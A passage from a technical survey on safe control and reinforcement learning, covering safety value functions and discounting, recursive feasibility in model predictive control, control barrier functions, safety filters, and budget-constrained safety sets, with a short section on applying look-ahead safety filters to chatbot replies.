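A learning agent may not know f, only the transitions it has observed. In temporal-difference learning, it keeps an estimate V and, after each transition from s to s′, moves V(s) part of the way towards a target computed from V(s′). The standard proof that V converges to the correct values requires the update to be a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the largest difference between any two estimates by at most a fixed factor below 1. Repeated updates then converge to the unique solution from any starting estimate.

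The safety Bellman equation doesn't have this property. Taking a maximum or minimum never enlarges a difference, but it may not reduce one, so the equation can have more than one solution. For example, if a car is parked 3 units from the wall and the policy leaves it there, the next state is the same as the current one and the equation becomes V = max{−3, V}. Every number from −3 upwards solves it, including +7, which would mean the parked car is going to crash.

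These wrong solutions never label an unsafe state safe. Let W be any solution, and in each state choose the action whose next state s′ has the lowest W. The equation implies W(s) ≥ h(s) and W(s) ≥ W(s′), so W never rises along the run and W(s) is at least as large as every later constraint value. Hence W ≥ V_h* everywhere. The states with W ≤ 0 form a controlled invariant set inside the constraint set, though it may be too small or empty. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, prove a similar result for values that record only "safe" or "unsafe": every solution, except the one that labels everything unsafe, marks out a controlled invariant set free of failures.

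### The discounted version

Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, had already used a discount to get a contraction with a unique solution. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, made the idea usable with standard learning algorithms. Their equation, with the signs used here, is

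V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), minₐ V(s′) }

One can read γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ it ends now, and only the present constraint value counts. The next state's value has weight γ, so each update shrinks the largest difference between any two candidate value functions to at most γ times its size. The parked car's equation now has only one solution, −3. Fisac and colleagues checked their results against analytic and numerical solutions and learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions, far more than grid-based methods can handle.

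However, discounting changes the answer. With γ = 0.5, the whole-number car braking from (5, 4) gets these values:

| State (d, v) | h | True value V_h* | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 4) | −5 | +1 | −2.875 |
| (2, 3) | −2 | +1 | −0.75 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | +1 | +0.5 |
| (−1, 1) | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The car cannot avoid a crash from the first row on, but the discounted value becomes positive only at (0, 2), one step before the car passes the wall. When h never falls, as on this run, the equation reduces to a weighted average of the constraint values: 0.5 × (−5) + 0.25 × (−2) + 0.125 × 0 + 0.125 × 1 = −2.875. The result is negative because the car's current distance from the wall outweighs the crash three steps later.

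The exact discounted value never classifies a state in the persistent safety set as unsafe. Substituting V_h* into the right-hand side of the discounted equation gives (1 − γ)h + γV_h*, which is at most V_h* because h ≤ V_h*. Further updates can only lower the result, so the discounted solution is at most V_h* everywhere. The set where the discounted solution is at most zero is therefore an outer approximation of the persistent safety set.

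A larger γ helps, and the state (5, 4) gets a positive value once γ exceeds about 0.895. But a car at speed 10 needs 45 units to stop, and at (44, 10) the discounted value is still −0.62 with γ = 0.99. Making that value positive requires a γ of about 0.994. Without a top speed, no single γ below 1 is enough for every state. Raising γ also weakens the contraction. With γ = 0.99, a hundred updates of every state may leave 37% of the initial error, and with γ = 0.999 it takes a thousand to guarantee the same reduction.

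### What later work does about it

The usual remedy is to raise γ towards 1 during training, and recent work still relies on that limit. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses the discounted equation because it converges to the exact one as γ approaches 1. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* also obtains its safe set in this limit. Its equation averages the value over random next states, which creates a second problem. If an action leads to a value of −4 with probability 99% and +10 with probability 1%, the average is −3.86, so the action counts as safe despite the 1% chance of a violation.

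In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the discounted version on a simulated humanoid robot that had to keep its balance on flat ground, on rough ground, or while avoiding thrown balls. They raised γ from 0.9 to 0.99. Of the states from which the robot's policy would later break the constraint, the learned value function classified 49% as safe on flat ground and 60% in each of the other two tasks. The discount was probably not the main cause, because a nearly undiscounted version that also used one-step targets did almost as badly (47% to 60%). With one-step targets, information about a fall moves back only one step per update, and training lasted 2,000 steps.

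Their own method uses a longer stretch of observed steps. Its target combines the largest constraint value over a random number of steps, 100 on average, with the estimate for the state after them. To get a contraction, this estimate is sometimes left out, more often for longer stretches. The share of doomed states classified as safe fell to 0.2%, 6.5% and 6.1%. On the physical robot it was 20% for balance and 31% for the thrown balls, compared with 45% and 72% for the discounted version. These figures are still high for a safety monitor. The method also evaluates only the robot's current policy, so it can't distinguish states where failure is unavoidable from those where a better policy would prevent it. Chen and colleagues also prove that the method's exact solution approaches the true value from below, so the remaining bias again makes states appear safer than they are.

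Hsu and colleagues instead require the system to reach a target without breaking the constraint on the way. An episode that ends early has not reached the target, so discounting now makes a state less likely to qualify. They prove that the resulting set always lies inside the true one and grows towards it as γ approaches 1. If the target is known to be safe forever, such as a car parked short of the wall, every state in the set is persistently safe. However, this requires knowing such a target, and the set leaves out safe states from which the system cannot reach it. The proof covers only exact solutions. With neural networks, between 6.6% and 7.9% of the predicted successes failed for a simple car model, and about 20% failed for a simulated lunar lander.

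*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a related value, which equals βᵏ if the system safely reaches a known base set for the first time at step k, and 0 if it never does. With β = 0.5 and standing still as the base set, (10, 4) has value 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 and (5, 4) has value 0. Discounting makes the value smaller for later arrivals but never zero, so under deterministic dynamics a positive value still identifies the states from which the system safely reaches the base set. Under random dynamics, a positive value shows only that a safe arrival is possible.

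One can also multiply the constraint value itself by the discount γᵗ, which doesn't change its sign. In *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) prove that this gives a contraction whose solution matches the corresponding Hamilton-Jacobi value. They work with reaching a target in continuous time and note that avoidance is analogous. In discrete time the avoidance equation becomes V(s) = max{h(s), γ minₐ V(s′)}. At (5, 4) with γ = 0.5 it gives +0.125, which has the right sign.

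This version is exact in theory, but its values give a learning system little information. Over an infinite horizon, every persistently safe state has the value 0, because γᵗh(sₜ) shrinks towards zero from below, so the value no longer shows the safety margin. Doomed states have positive values, but these can be very close to zero. The value at (44, 10) is 0.5⁹, or about 0.002, which a small error in a neural network can hide.

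Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) meet the same difficulty in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*. Their function is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. It is exactly zero in a policy's feasible region, but a trained network outputs small positive numbers almost everywhere, so they treat anything up to 0.1 as safe. With γ = 0.99, this would accept a state from which a violation is certain in 230 steps.

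Castellano and colleagues drop the discount and train a classifier to label state-action pairs as safe or unsafe until its labels satisfy the exact equation on all the transitions collected so far. To keep it from labelling everything unsafe, they supply examples known to be safe. In a preliminary test on a pendulum, it did better than the discounted method of Fisac and colleagues. The equation has several solutions, but their theorem shows that every solution except the all-unsafe one describes a set in which the system can stay. However, the theorem requires the equation to hold in every state, and training checks only the transitions the agent has seen.

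## How does a controller avoid running out of safe actions while it runs?

Many controllers don't use the persistent safety set or its value function. They simulate a few steps ahead and accept any plan that satisfies the constraint over those steps. Such a controller can steer a system from a safe state into one where it can't avoid eventually violating the constraint, because the controller doesn't check what happens after the plan's last step.

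Suppose the whole-number car is at (9, 4), and its controller looks two steps ahead and prefers to hold the speed. Holding it leads to (5, 4), and braking from there leads to (2, 3), so the plan passes the check and the car moves to (5, 4). As the earlier example showed, the car can survive only two more steps from there, so the controller finds a plan at (5, 4) but none at (2, 3). The car could have stopped from (9, 4) with 3 units to spare. After it held its speed, it could no longer stop in time, but the check didn't fail until the car reached (2, 3).

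A long enough look-ahead prevents this. If the car has a top speed of 5, five steps are enough. After the first step of a five-step plan, the car can still make four more safe steps, and at speeds up to 5, a car that can make four safe steps can stay safe forever. Four steps are too few because they would let a car at (14, 5) hold its speed and arrive at (9, 5), where it needs 10 units to stop but has only 9.

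Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a car approaching a wall, with a controller that could brake at up to 10 m/s² but was set to brake as little as possible. With a short look-ahead, the controller crashed from some states in which full braking would have avoided the wall. With a look-ahead of ten 0.1-second steps, it stayed safe from nearly every state in the persistent safety set.

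### Plans that end in a safe place

Model predictive control (MPC) is the standard form of such planning. At every step, the controller chooses the next N actions to minimise a cost function while keeping every predicted state within the constraint. It applies only the first action, observes the new state and plans again.

A designer can make a short planning horizon safe by adding a terminal constraint, which requires the last predicted state to lie in a controlled invariant set C inside the constraint set. The planning problem then has recursive feasibility, which means that if it has a solution now, it will have one at every later step. The proof builds the next plan from the current one.

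1. Suppose the current plan satisfies the constraint at every step and ends in a state z in C.
2. The controller applies the first action. If the model is accurate, the system moves to the first predicted state.
3. The remaining N − 1 actions lead from this state to z, through states that the old plan has already checked.
4. Because C is controlled invariant, z has an action that keeps the system in C. Appending this action gives a new plan of N steps that satisfies the constraint and ends in C.
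5. The new state therefore has a solution too, and the same argument applies at every later step.

For the car, let C be the set of all states in which it is stopped at or before the wall. At (6, 4) with N = 4, the plan is to brake through (3, 3), (1, 2) and (0, 1) to (0, 0). One step later, the plan's last three actions still bring the car to rest, and the controller appends a fourth that keeps it there. From (5, 4), no plan of any length stops the car before it passes the wall, so a controller with this terminal constraint would not hold the car's speed at (9, 4), since that leads to (5, 4).

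The proof holds for any plan that meets the constraints, so the controller doesn't have to find the best one. If the optimiser runs out of time, the controller can use the previous plan with the appended action.

However, a short horizon and a small terminal set together severely restrict the controller. With N = 4, a car at speed 4 must brake immediately even if the wall is 1,000 units away, because it needs all four steps to stop. With N = 5, it can hold its speed for one step and then brake. Because it replans at every step, it can keep holding its speed until the wall is near. The designer can also enlarge C. If C is the whole persistent safety set, one step of planning is enough, but the designer must first compute that set.

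Designers often use their knowledge of the machine to choose a small terminal set. A car can park, while a fixed-wing aircraft can loiter in circles because it can't stop in the air. Hobbs and colleagues also describe a spacecraft that must keep its distance from another one and never run out of fuel. Certain elliptical orbits around the other craft need no thrust, so the spacecraft satisfies both constraints from then on once it reaches such an orbit that is large enough.

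Step 2 of the proof fails if the system doesn't go where the model predicts. As a remedy, Hobbs and colleagues mention having the controller check a tube around the planned path that contains all the states disturbances could cause. A wider tube leaves fewer acceptable plans.

### Initially feasible and endlessly feasible states

A planning problem can have a solution in a state that is not safe, and a poorly designed planner can run out of safe actions even if it starts in a safe state. In their feasibility theory, Yang and colleagues call a state *initially feasible* if the planning problem has a solution there, and *endlessly feasible* if the problem also has a solution at every later step, whichever feasible plans the controller chooses. Endless feasibility covers all feasible plans because the controller chooses among them using a cost function, which does not account for safety.

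With the two-step look-ahead and no terminal constraint, three states of the whole-number car show the difference.

| State (d, v) | Initially feasible | Persistently safe | Endlessly feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 4) | yes | no | no |
| (8, 0) | yes | yes | no |
| (7, 0) | yes | yes | yes |

The car at (8, 0) is standing still and could stay there forever, but the two-step check also lets it accelerate through (7, 1) and (5, 2) to (2, 3), where no plan exists. If it starts closer to the wall, at (7, 0), it doesn't have enough room to reach a speed that requires checking more than two steps ahead. Starting further away therefore makes failure possible with this planner, even though it gives the car more room to brake.

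Yang and colleagues prove that if the planning constraint is no stricter than the real constraint, the persistent safety set contains every endlessly feasible state, and every persistently safe state is initially feasible. A longer planning horizon shrinks the initially feasible region and can only enlarge the endlessly feasible one, so both approach the persistent safety set. A terminal constraint makes the two regions equal at any horizon, because the proof of recursive feasibility holds for every feasible plan, but this shared region may still be smaller than the persistent safety set.

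The same distinction applies to learned policies, which don't solve a planning problem while they run. Yang and colleagues trained a neural network to satisfy the constraint for ten steps. After ten training iterations, it could do this from many starting states but still crashed later. Testing a half-trained policy for only ten steps would therefore overestimate its safety. After 10,000 iterations, both of the network's regions were close to those of the MPC controller.

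### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function replaces the plan with a condition on the next step alone. It is a function b that is negative wherever the constraint fails, and for which every state with b(s) ≥ 0 has an action that satisfies

b(s′) ≥ (1 − α) b(s),

where α is a fixed number above 0 and at most 1. If b(s) ≥ 0, the right-hand side is at least zero, so b(s′) ≥ 0 as well. The set where b ≥ 0 is therefore forward invariant under any policy that always satisfies the condition. The number α limits how fast the system may use up its margin. With α = 0.1, each step must preserve at least 90% of the margin, and with α = 1 the system only has to stay in the set.

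The car's distance to the wall, b = d, is not a control barrier function. Since d′ = d − v′, the condition becomes v′ ≤ αd. With α = 0.5, the condition allows a car at (10, 4) any new speed up to 5, so the car may accelerate to (5, 5). There the condition requires a speed of at most 2.5, but the brakes can only reduce the speed to 4. No available action satisfies the condition, and the car can no longer avoid the wall. The choice b = d fails because the brakes are limited, and it would work if they could stop the car in one step.

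The function b = d − v(v − 1)/2 takes this limit into account by subtracting the braking distance. Braking shortens this distance by exactly as much as the car moves forward, so b stays the same, as it does when a car at rest stays at rest. Every state with b ≥ 0 therefore has an action that satisfies the condition, whatever α is. This b is the safety value V_h* with its sign reversed, so the set it protects is the whole persistent safety set. Holding the speed lowers b by v, and accelerating lowers it by 2v + 1. At speed 4, the condition permits these actions only from the following distances:

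| α | Hold speed 4 | Accelerate to speed 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | d ≥ 10 | d ≥ 15 |
| 0.5 | d ≥ 14 | d ≥ 24 |
| 0.1 | d ≥ 46 | d ≥ 96 |

A smaller α makes the car slow down earlier, although the set of safe states is the same in every row.

In continuous time, the corresponding condition is that the rate of change of b must be at least −αb. With b = d, this rate is −v, which doesn't depend on the brakes, so the condition would compare the speed with the distance without restricting the present action. Subtracting the braking distance fixes this too, because the rate of change of the speed depends directly on the brakes. The *safety index*, a related function that Yang and colleagues also test, combines the constraint value with its rates of change for the same reason. It also needs suitable parameters when actions are limited. With one setting that violated the design rule, the problem had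 a solution in states from which the car later ran out of permitted actions.

For their braking car, Yang and colleagues used b = d − kv². With k = 0.05, the subtracted term is the braking distance at a deceleration of 10 m/s². With k = 0.5 it is ten times as long, and the controller braked immediately in a state where it could safely have waited. They chose α = 0.1 by trial and did not verify that some action always satisfies the condition. With k = 0.05, none does at the boundary, because their simulation moves the car at its old speed for the whole time step. Full braking from 10 m/s then takes 5.5 m, whereas the formula allows 5 m, and each step of full braking lowers b by 0.05 m. The error is small and would shrink with shorter time steps, but it shows that a valid barrier in continuous time may not be valid for a controller that acts ten times a second.

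### Filters that switch or correct

A safety filter checks each action that another controller proposes and replaces any that would take the system out of a controlled invariant set. The other controller may be a person or a neural network. Engineers can verify the filter separately, and they don't have to repeat that work when the main controller changes. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 during a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues report that the automatic ground collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

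If the designer knows the persistent safety set, the filter can be a simple switch. It lets an action through if the next state is in the set and otherwise applies the safest action. No filter that guarantees safety can intervene less, because every action it blocks leads to a state from which no policy can guarantee safety. (Shielding, described earlier, is the same idea with a set computed from a game.)

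Such a switch can make the ride jerky. Suppose the whole-number car starts from (10, 4) and its controller proposes to accelerate at every step. The switch makes the car brake until it can safely accelerate again, so its speed goes 4, 3, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish filters that hand back control as soon as the system is in the safe set from *latched* filters, which keep control until the system meets a release condition. A latched filter would avoid the stop-and-go motion but override the main controller for longer.

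A barrier-based filter leaves the proposed action unchanged if it satisfies the barrier condition and otherwise chooses the closest action that does. At (20, 4) with α = 0.5, if the proposed action is to accelerate, the filter would hold the speed instead, while the switch would let the car accelerate. In continuous time, when the motion depends linearly on the action, finding the closest action is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. With one barrier and no limits on the action, an explicit formula gives the closest action.

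This correction keeps the system safe but may prevent it from finishing its task. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that even if the original controller reaches its goal from every starting point, the filtered system may come to rest in the wrong place, cycle forever, or move away without limit.

An unwanted resting point can arise when a wall stands between a robot and its goal. The controller always drives straight towards the goal, and the filter removes the part of the motion that leads into the wall. The robot therefore slides along the wall to the point nearest the goal, where the sideways part of the motion is zero, and stops. If something pushes it a little to one side, it slides back. With a round pillar instead of a wall, the robot also stops if it arrives exactly opposite the goal, but a small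 sideways push, even from noise, then sends it around the pillar.

Designers cannot always remove these resting points. If the safe region surrounds an obstacle, the best possible result is a single resting point that the system leaves after a small push. Chen and colleagues therefore tune the original controller together with the filter, using simulated runs scored by how close the system gets to its goal. Their method keeps the original controller stable throughout training. In obstacle-avoidance experiments, it could remove resting points that had trapped nearby trajectories, and the system stayed in the safe set. The method covers only linear systems with linear controllers. It also does not address the car's problem of weak brakes, because its definition of a barrier function puts no limits on the actions.

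### Filters that keep a spare plan

A predictive filter searches for a safe plan that begins with the proposed action and ends in a small terminal set. It doesn't need a barrier function or a precomputed persistent safety set. If it finds a plan, it applies the proposed action and stores the rest of the plan. If it finds none, it applies the next action of the stored plan and adds an action to the end that keeps the system in the terminal set. Recursive feasibility guarantees that the filter always has a stored plan to follow.

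*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) describes a filter that searches for a safe plan by trying hundreds of random action sequences. If the model is accurate, a failed search cannot make the system unsafe, because the filter still has its spare plan. It only makes the filter intervene unnecessarily. This safety guarantee requires that the filter finds a safe plan at the first step and that every spare plan it stores ends in the terminal set. If the terminal set contains only states where the vehicle is standing still, the horizon must be longer than the time the vehicle needs to stop.

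Trying many random action sequences also limits how often the filter can miss a safe plan. If the filter tries at least (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1) sequences, finds none safe, and intervenes, then with confidence 1 − β, a further random sequence would be safe with probability at most ε. For ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, this takes 757 sequences. However, the bound applies only to sequences drawn by the filter's own sampling method, so if that method never tries steering left, the bound can hold even though a safe path leads left.

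In tests by Park and colleagues, the method of drawing sequences mattered more than the number drawn. They placed a simulated robot at every free point of a fine grid among obstacles and counted the points at which the filter intervened. Increasing the number of sequences from 379 to 7,569 reduced this count by less than 4%. Switching from a rival method, which concentrates its samples around one path, to their own, which spreads them over several, reduced it by about 18%. In one run, the robot got stuck with the rival filter but reached the goal with theirs.

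The second test used a neural network that steers vehicles through a crossing without traffic lights. Without the filter, collisions occurred in 4 of 100 cases with three vehicles, 12 with four and 15 with five. With the filter there were none, but it intervened in 8, 21 and 38 cases. With five vehicles, it therefore intervened in at least 23 cases that would have ended without a collision anyway. Since the filter used the same equations of motion as the simulation, the test doesn't show how well the filter works when its predictions are wrong.

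A backup-plan filter saves most of the search by fixing one emergency policy in advance, such as "brake fully" or "change to the free lane". Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compare three versions:

- *Model predictive shielding* simulates the main controller for one update interval and then the backup policy. It lets the main controller continue if this run satisfies the constraint and ends in the terminal set. Otherwise it switches to the backup policy.
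- *Gatekeeper* also tries later switching times, up to a limit, and keeps the latest one that works.
- *Backup control barrier functions* use simulations of the backup policy to define a set of safe states and a barrier condition. The filter then applies the action closest to the proposed one, as other barrier-based filters do.

Each filter has to intervene sooner when its backup policy is worse. If the backup is the cautious driver's gentle braking rather than full braking, a filter that checks one step ahead starts to brake about twice as far from the wall.

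Waiting to switch to the backup policy can help when obstacles move. For example, a car in a clear lane may have a backup policy of moving two lanes to the right while another vehicle approaches in the lane between. The manoeuvre will soon be impossible, so model predictive shielding carries it out while it is still possible. Gatekeeper also checks later switching times, so it can let the car drive straight on and change lanes after the other vehicle has passed. Later switching times don't help a car in front of a fixed wall with full braking as its backup, because driving on only makes stopping harder.

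Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the main controller in charge in every state where model predictive shielding does, provided gatekeeper's search includes the same first interval. In their simulations, gatekeeper also did so in many more states. They simulated two tasks. One was the highway scene, and the other took place in a corridor with a side pocket, where an obstacle as wide as the corridor kept passing at twice the robot's top speed. The table gives the share of time each filter left the main controller in charge, averaged over five trials.

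| Filter | Corridor | Reached the goal? | Highway | Reached the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | no | 60.8% | yes |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 67.5% | yes |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 100% | yes |

In the corridor, the first two filters kept sending the robot back to the pocket, where it was safe but made no progress. Running the simulations in parallel reduced gatekeeper's average computing time in the corridor from about 11 milliseconds to 1.3 milliseconds, the same as for model predictive shielding.

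These results favour gatekeeper, which one of the paper's four authors helped to develop, and both scenes suit a filter that can delay switching to its backup. Gatekeeper also has to predict what the main controller and the obstacles will do further ahead, up to 10 seconds in the corridor. Hobbs and colleagues warn that predictions become more sensitive to noise as the simulated backup run gets longer. If gatekeeper's search limit is too short, or the switching times it tries are too far apart, it behaves almost like model predictive shielding.

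The choice of filter thus depends largely on what the designer already knows about the system.

| Filter | What the designer must supply | What determines how much it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive switch | The persistent safety set or V_h* | Nothing beyond the set itself |
| Barrier-based | A valid barrier function and a model of the next step | The size of the protected set and the choice of α |
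| Predictive | A model, a terminal set and a search method | The horizon, the terminal set and the quality of the search |
| Backup-plan | A model, a terminal set and one backup policy | The backup policy and the switching times it tries |

### Could a filter protect a conversation?

A chatbot's reply can be harmless at first and still lead to harm several steps later. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) therefore proposes safety filters for generative AI. In its example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. The reply "take a bowl" breaks no rule, but the child may pick a metal bowl and put it in the microwave. A filter that looks ahead would change the reply to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

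To apply a filter, one has to say what the state, the actions and a failure are.

- The **state** has three parts: the state of the world, the AI system's internal representation of the conversation, and the person's beliefs and intentions. The system cannot observe the person's part directly.
- An **action** is the system's next word or sentence, or something it does outside the conversation, such as an online operation. The person's actions affect the next state too.
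- A **failure** is a violation of one of the person's critical needs, such as a serious injury or an irreparable financial loss. Bajcsy and Fisac treat these needs as hard constraints. What the person merely prefers belongs in the objective.

In a conversation, the person's behaviour is the disturbance, so the filter must find a reply after which the conversation can stay safe whatever the person does. Taken literally, no reply meets this requirement, because the child could put a metal bowl in the microwave after any answer. Similarly, a car that might slide even while standing still has an empty persistent safety set. Bajcsy and Fisac want the filter to guard against pessimistic but plausible behaviour, and suggest using generative models to simulate how people respond. The guarantee would then cover only behaviour that the simulated people can produce.

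They contrast this approach with monitors that only detect unsafe inputs, and argue that detection must come with a way to steer the conversation back to safety. This is harder for a chatbot than for a car, because a conversation has no obvious equivalent of parking. If the chatbot refuses to answer or ends the conversation, the child may still find a metal bowl.

Bajcsy and Fisac present their filter as a challenge for the two fields to work on together, rather than a finished system. To test such a filter, researchers would have to follow conversations through to their consequences, because "take a bowl" would pass if each reply were rated on its own. They would also have to count how often the filter changed harmless replies, as Park and colleagues did in their test with vehicles at a crossing.

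## When some cost is allowed, is there always an action within the budget?

The controllers described so far must never violate their constraint, but some harms, such as wear on a machine, are tolerable in small amounts. Brahmanage and Kumar train a navigation policy for the crowded Singapore Strait that incurs a cost of 1 each time the ship comes within 555 m of another vessel. A controller for such a task has a budget δ, the expected future cost it may still incur, and must identify the actions that would commit it to exceeding this budget.

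### The smallest cost still to come

Let V_C^π(s) be the expected sum of γᵗc(sₜ, aₜ) when policy π starts in state s. The optimal cost value function V_C*(s) is the smallest such sum that any policy achieves. If the first action is a, the smallest sum is

Q_C*(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ E[V_C*(s′)],

where E averages over the possible next states s′.

These functions are easier to learn than the safety value function V_h*. In their feasibility theory, Yang and colleagues point out that the Bellman equation for a discounted sum of costs is already a contraction, so it has a single solution. Ordinary reinforcement learning can find this solution by minimising cost instead of maximising reward.

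Brahmanage and Kumar use the two functions to define sets that depend on the budget:

- The **budget-conditioned persistent safety set** S_P(δ) contains the states with V_C*(s) ≤ δ.
- The **admissible actions** A_P(s, δ) are the actions with Q_C*(s, a) ≤ δ.

Raising the budget can only enlarge these sets. If no step costs more than c_max, the future cost never exceeds c_max/(1 − γ), so a budget that large allows every action in every state.

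Brahmanage and Kumar make the budget part of the state, because the same state can be acceptable with one budget and not with another. The **feasible state subspace** is the set of all pairs (s, δ) with V_C*(s) ≤ δ. ("Subspace" here means a subset, not a vector subspace.) On a graph with states on the horizontal axis and the budget on the vertical axis, it is the region on or above the curve V_C*.

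*A Uniform-grid Discretization Algorithm for Stochastic Control with Risk Constraints* (2015) contains an earlier form of the idea. It also pairs states with thresholds, over a finite number of steps. The lowest threshold allowed in a state is the lowest risk that any policy can achieve from that state, and a pair with a lower threshold has infinite cost.

### A ship with two routes

Suppose a ship is at junction A and γ = 0.9. It can take a short, busy channel, which costs 4 and ends the voyage. Or it can take a detour, which costs 1 and leads to B, where the ship must incur a further cost of 2 before the voyage ends.

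The smallest future cost from B is V_C*(B) = 2. At A, the channel has Q_C* = 4 and the detour has Q_C* = 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so V_C*(A) = 2.8.

| Budget at A | Channel (4) admissible? | Detour (2.8) admissible? | Is A in S_P(δ)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | yes |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes |

With a budget of 2, a controller that checked only the immediate cost would choose the detour, because its first step costs 1. The ship would then reach B, where it could no longer keep the total within 2. The car that checks only its next position makes the same mistake.

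These values are averages, so they don't limit the cost of a single run. If the cost at B were 0 or 4 with equal probability, V_C*(B) would still be 2 and the table would not change. But half of the detours would cost 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, which exceeds a budget of 3.

### Why an admissible action exists

Brahmanage and Kumar prove that every state in S_P(δ) has at least one admissible action. The proof compares the possible first actions.

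1. Every policy has to choose a first action in s, perhaps at random. Its expected cost is therefore an average of the costs that follow the different first actions, and this average cannot be below the smallest Q_C*(s, a).
2. Let a* be the action with the smallest Q_C*(s, a). A policy that takes a* and then continues as cheaply as possible has exactly this expected cost. Hence V_C*(s) = minₐ Q_C*(s, a) = Q_C*(s, a*).
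3. If s is in S_P(δ), then V_C*(s) ≤ δ. So Q_C*(s, a*) ≤ δ, and a* is admissible.

The converse also holds: if some action has Q_C*(s, a) ≤ δ, then V_C*(s) ≤ δ. The feasible state subspace is therefore exactly the set of state and budget pairs that have an admissible action.

Restricting the agent to admissible actions can rule out policies that a CMDP would allow. With a budget of 3, the restriction forbids the ship from ever taking the channel. A policy that takes the channel with probability 1/6 and the detour otherwise has an expected cost of (1/6) × 4 + (5/6) × 2.8 = 3, which is within the budget. If the channel earns more reward than the detour, this policy is better than always taking the detour. Brahmanage and Kumar acknowledge that under random dynamics their restriction may be stricter than the original constraint.

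The framework also extends to several kinds of cost, with a budget for each. The lemma then needs more care, because the action that minimizes one cost may not minimize another. Suppose there are only two actions, one with a fuel cost of 1 and a noise cost of 5, the other with a fuel cost of 5 and a noise cost of 1. If each budget is 2, each budget allows one of the actions, but neither action satisfies both budgets.

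### When no action attains the minimum

The proof assumes that some action has the smallest Q_C*(s, a). As with V_h*, this can fail only when there are infinitely many actions. When it fails, V_C*(s) is a lower limit that the costs approach but never reach. If the budget δ is above this limit, some action still fits within the budget. If δ equals the limit, the state satisfies V_C*(s) ≤ δ but has no admissible action.

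The drone from an earlier example shows that there may be no action within the budget, even when V_C* is within it. The drone must take off at once, with a battery of any size, and can never land. Suppose it incurs a cost of 1 when the battery runs out, which ends the run. A larger battery postpones this cost, so the discounted cost can be made arbitrarily close to zero but never zero. V_C* is therefore 0 on the ground. A large enough battery keeps the discounted cost within any positive budget, but no battery keeps it within a budget of zero.

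This matters most for hard constraints. Costs are never negative, so every state in S_P(0) has V_C*(s) = 0 and lies on the boundary.

*On the Convergence of Optimal Actions for Markov Decision Processes* (2015) reviews the conditions under which an optimal policy exists. Early results required compact action sets, but later ones allow unbounded sets if, for any given amount, the actions that cost no more than that amount form a compact set. The drone would meet this condition if each unit of battery had a price, because a very large battery would then cost more than it saves.

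When there are infinitely many states, a policy also needs a consistent rule for choosing among minimising actions. *Average optimality for continuous-time Markov decision processes in polish spaces* quotes a theorem that gives such a rule if the action sets are compact and the values vary continuously with the action. A more general theorem in *Average-Cost Optimality Results for Borel-Space Markov Decision Processes with Universally Measurable Policies* (2021) doesn't need these assumptions. Its rule picks an exact minimiser wherever one exists and otherwise an action whose value is within any chosen ε of the infimum. A designer who accepts only states with V_C*(s) ≤ δ − ε therefore always has an admissible action.

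### One policy's region and the largest region

Earlier work often measured cost under one policy. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) calls a state feasible under π if the cost value V_C^π(s) is within the threshold, and infeasible if the cost value exceeds the threshold under every policy. *FAWAC* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same distinction. It calls an action with no immediate cost temporarily safe, and uses "persistent safety" only for a future cost within the budget.

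Suppose the budget is 3. If a captain always takes the channel, his cost from A is 4, so A is outside the feasible region of his policy. But A is still in S_P(3), because the detour has a cost of 2.8.

Ma and colleagues introduced their definition because the usual CMDP constraint averages over starting states. Suppose the ship starts half the time at A, from which every voyage incurs a cost of 4, and half the time in a harbour, where it incurs no cost. The captain's average cost is 2, so he satisfies a threshold of 3 even though every voyage from A exceeds it. Ma and colleagues instead require the policy to meet the threshold from every starting state where some policy can do so. If all starting states are feasible, any policy that meets this requirement also satisfies the averaged constraint.

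They train a penalty weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, for each state to find the infeasible states. The weight rises while the state's expected cost is above the threshold and falls while it is below, but never drops below zero. In theory, the weight settles at zero if the constraint doesn't restrict the best policy, settles at a positive value if it does, and grows without limit if no policy can satisfy it. In practice, they have to choose a cut-off above which a weight counts as infinite. During training, a high weight may also mean only that the agent hasn't yet found a policy that keeps the cost within the threshold.

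Koirala and colleagues note that the largest feasible set is not always known. To simplify their optimisation problem, they assume that this set contains every state in their data and that the initial policy is already feasible. They admit that the assumption about the data may fail, since the data can come from unsafe policies.

The definition of the largest set requires only that some policy meets the budget from each state. This could in principle be a different policy for each state, but one policy works for all of them. In every state, let it take the action with the smallest Q_C*. Applying the Bellman equation n times along its run gives

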